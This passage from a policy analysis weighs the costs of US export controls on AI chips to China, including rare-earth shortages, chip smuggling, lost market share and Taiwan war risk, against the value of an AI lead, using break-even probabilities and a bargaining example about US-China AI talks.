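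Only part of the rare-earth shortage should count as a cost of compute denial, because the two countries are also fighting over tariffs, farm goods and Taiwan. But denial makes the shortage harder to end. A truce in the trade war expires on 10 January 2027, and any shortage that continues because of the chip rule would count among the rule's costs. A short interruption might cost little, but one that stopped car or weapons factories could cost more than all of Nvidia's lost sales.

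Enforcement has its own costs, and weak enforcement reduces the benefit. SemiAnalysis found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so that is about a million chips, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range for the number smuggled by the end of 2025.

Companies do much of the work of enforcing export controls. Stepansky (2026) reported in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* that Nvidia plans to make the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips verify who and where their users are. These checks also apply to customers who have nothing to do with China. Buyers in Brazil or Indonesia, who now face licence requirements too, may come to see the supply of American chips as unreliable.

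Denying China chips could reduce US influence over the technology others build on. Chan testified that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. Chinese chips had nearly 41% in 2025. Programmers who switch to Chinese chips write their software for those chips rather than Nvidia's.

Outside China, the loss has been small so far because Huawei has few chips to export. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre abroad that a Chinese company both owned and ran. He calculated that the 35,000 Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates that year had half the computing power of all the chips Huawei made in China. He also points out that selling H200s to Chinese cloud companies would help them compete abroad for the first time. Chip sales could therefore help Nvidia but hurt American cloud companies.

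The hardest cost to estimate is any change in the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the controls may reduce China's dependence on Taiwanese factories while the United States still relies on them, so a war would hurt the United States relatively more. If such a war would cost $10 trillion, raising its probability by one in 1,000 would have an expected cost of $10 billion. Nobody can measure such a small change, and a shortage of advanced chips might instead make China more cautious.

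### Putting numbers into the test

These costs suggest a low case of perhaps $10 billion a year, if Nvidia finds other buyers and China does little, and a high case of $100 billion. Over five years that is $50 billion or $500 billion. The break-even probability then depends on what the extra lead would be worth if it made the difference. These are again illustrations:

| Cost over five years | Benefit worth $1 trillion | Benefit worth $10 trillion |
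|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 5% | 0.5% |
| $500 billion | 50% | 5% |

Multiplying the chance that AI arrives in time by the 12.5% chance that three extra months cross an unknown threshold gives 7.5% for someone with a median forecast of three years, 3% for someone with a forecast of ten years, and 1.6% for someone with a forecast of 20 years. All three should support the controls if the break-even probability is 0.5%, only the person with the three-year forecast should if it is 5%, and none of them should if it is 50%.

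This calculation leaves out the month that the controls might subtract if AI arrives late. Including it reduces the three-year forecaster's figure from 7.5% to 5.9%, which still passes at 5%. For the ten-year forecaster, the expected gain disappears, so the controls fail the test however small their cost and however large the prize. For people who expect AI to arrive late, the effect of the controls on Chinese chipmaking therefore matters more than Nvidia's lost sales.

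The calculation treats the value of a lead as money that goes to the leader. Someone who thinks a lead could prevent a catastrophe would value it at far more than $10 trillion, and almost any probability would then be high enough to justify denial. But denial might also cause a catastrophe, such as a war or a reckless race, so a very large estimate of either the benefit or the harm is useful only with an equally serious estimate of the other.

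### What each camp assumes

Supporters of tight controls generally assume that a larger lead is always better. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the November rule would protect the country's lead. He did not say how long that lead should be or by when the country would need it.

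McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as the only real American advantage. If he is right, selling them to China would give up the whole lead. But the lead would also end once China's factories catch up, so his argument is strongest for people who expect AI to become decisive before then. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, makes that expectation explicit by building its case around 2028.

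Nvidia and David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, have argued for selling chips to keep the world using American technology. On this view, a dominant share of the chip market lasts for decades and is worth far more than a few months' lead in models. Nvidia would profit from the sales.

This argument is weaker for China, because a seller can't keep a market that the government wants to close, as Beijing's limits on the H200 showed. It applies better to countries such as Brazil and Malaysia, which have no plan like China's to replace American chips.

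Nvidia has lately moved closer to the government's position. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the new checks on cloud users, the company also offered to support congressional limits on chip transfers.

People who stress adoption think a lead in models is worth little until companies and public services use them. They don't necessarily oppose controls. Chan calls controls a critical tool that has slowed China in the near term, but thinks they may speed up its chip industry later. He wants the government to put most of its effort into other priorities, including electricity, American open-weight models and computing power for universities. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers warn that a lack of electricity is holding up their data centres.

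For this camp, the main drawback of denial is that it takes attention from other policies. It does so only if controls and building power stations compete for the same officials and political support, which they may not. Adoption also requires chips, so even someone who sees no value in a lead of months could support denial to limit how widely a rival can use AI.

Chinese officials reject the premise that a lead justifies the controls. The commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and disrupting supply chains, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The foreign ministry called the US chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Lin's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

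Beijing's behaviour is more informative. A government that expected the next few months to decide everything would take every chip it could get, yet hundreds of thousands of H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a ploy to get better chips. That explanation is less convincing for the H200, which Washington had already agreed to sell, unless Beijing was holding out for even better chips. A simpler explanation is that China's leaders will accept slower progress now in return for independence later, as they would if they expected a long contest.

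Chinese AI companies seem to value the months more. DeepSeek repeated in December 2025 that computing power was its biggest constraint, and Moonshot expects much longer gaps between models if it loses access to chips abroad. Their complaints are good evidence that denial slows them down, though companies asking for a resource have reason to exaggerate their need.

### Does denial bring China to the table or drive it away?

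Some people, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect China to accept an agreement on AI only if the American lead is large. Opponents of the controls argue that they damage relations and make an agreement less likely.

In a simple bargaining example, a larger lead gets the leader better terms but doesn't widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to racing. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, and racing costs each of them 10. If the follower has a 40% chance of winning, the race is worth 30 to it and 50 to the leader, so both prefer any deal that gives the follower between 30 and 50. If denial cuts the follower's chance to 20%, the race is worth 10 to it and 70 to the leader, and both prefer any deal that gives the follower between 10 and 30.

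A larger lead thus gets the leader better terms, but the room for a deal is the same in both cases. Distrust can eliminate that room. A follower that accepts 20 today may fear that the leader will use the agreement to get further ahead and then demand more. Denial makes this fear more reasonable, since its stated purpose is to keep the follower behind.

The events of 2026 fit neither side's prediction well. After a September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

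China agreed to talks when the American lead looked unusually small. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead seemed to have shrunk from three years or more in 2022 to a matter of weeks. (Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, which makes some of the competing models.) A large lead was therefore not necessary to start talks, but it might still be necessary for a harder bargain, because the September agreement limits neither country's AI. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that it left the technology competition unresolved.

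Denying China computing power did not end its talks with the United States either. The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. By then the United States had restricted China's access to chips for four years, although it had recently relaxed its rules on the H200. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi broke with protocol to greet Trump at the airport, and that the two expected to meet again in December.

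Beijing has responded by continuing to talk and conceding slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China has learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. Holding something back gives it leverage if Washington gets tougher. So denial may make China's cooperation harder to win without preventing it. However, the latest rule is only weeks old, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect it to test the relationship.

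Washington could also trade the controls away, relaxing them in return for verified limits on dangerous AI or for rare earths. So far it has relaxed them for little. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, counts the easing of the technology embargo among China's gains from the year's summits and thinks the United States has gained nothing strategically. Trading the controls away gives up the lead they add, so a government can't count both the full lead and the full value of the concession as benefits of the same policy.

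Some cooperation between the United States and China may be useful whichever country leads in AI. Chan warns that criminals or terrorists could split an attack between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees all of it. Both governments would gain from sharing information about such users. If denial delayed that sharing, the delay would count against denial even for someone who thought every month of lead worth having.
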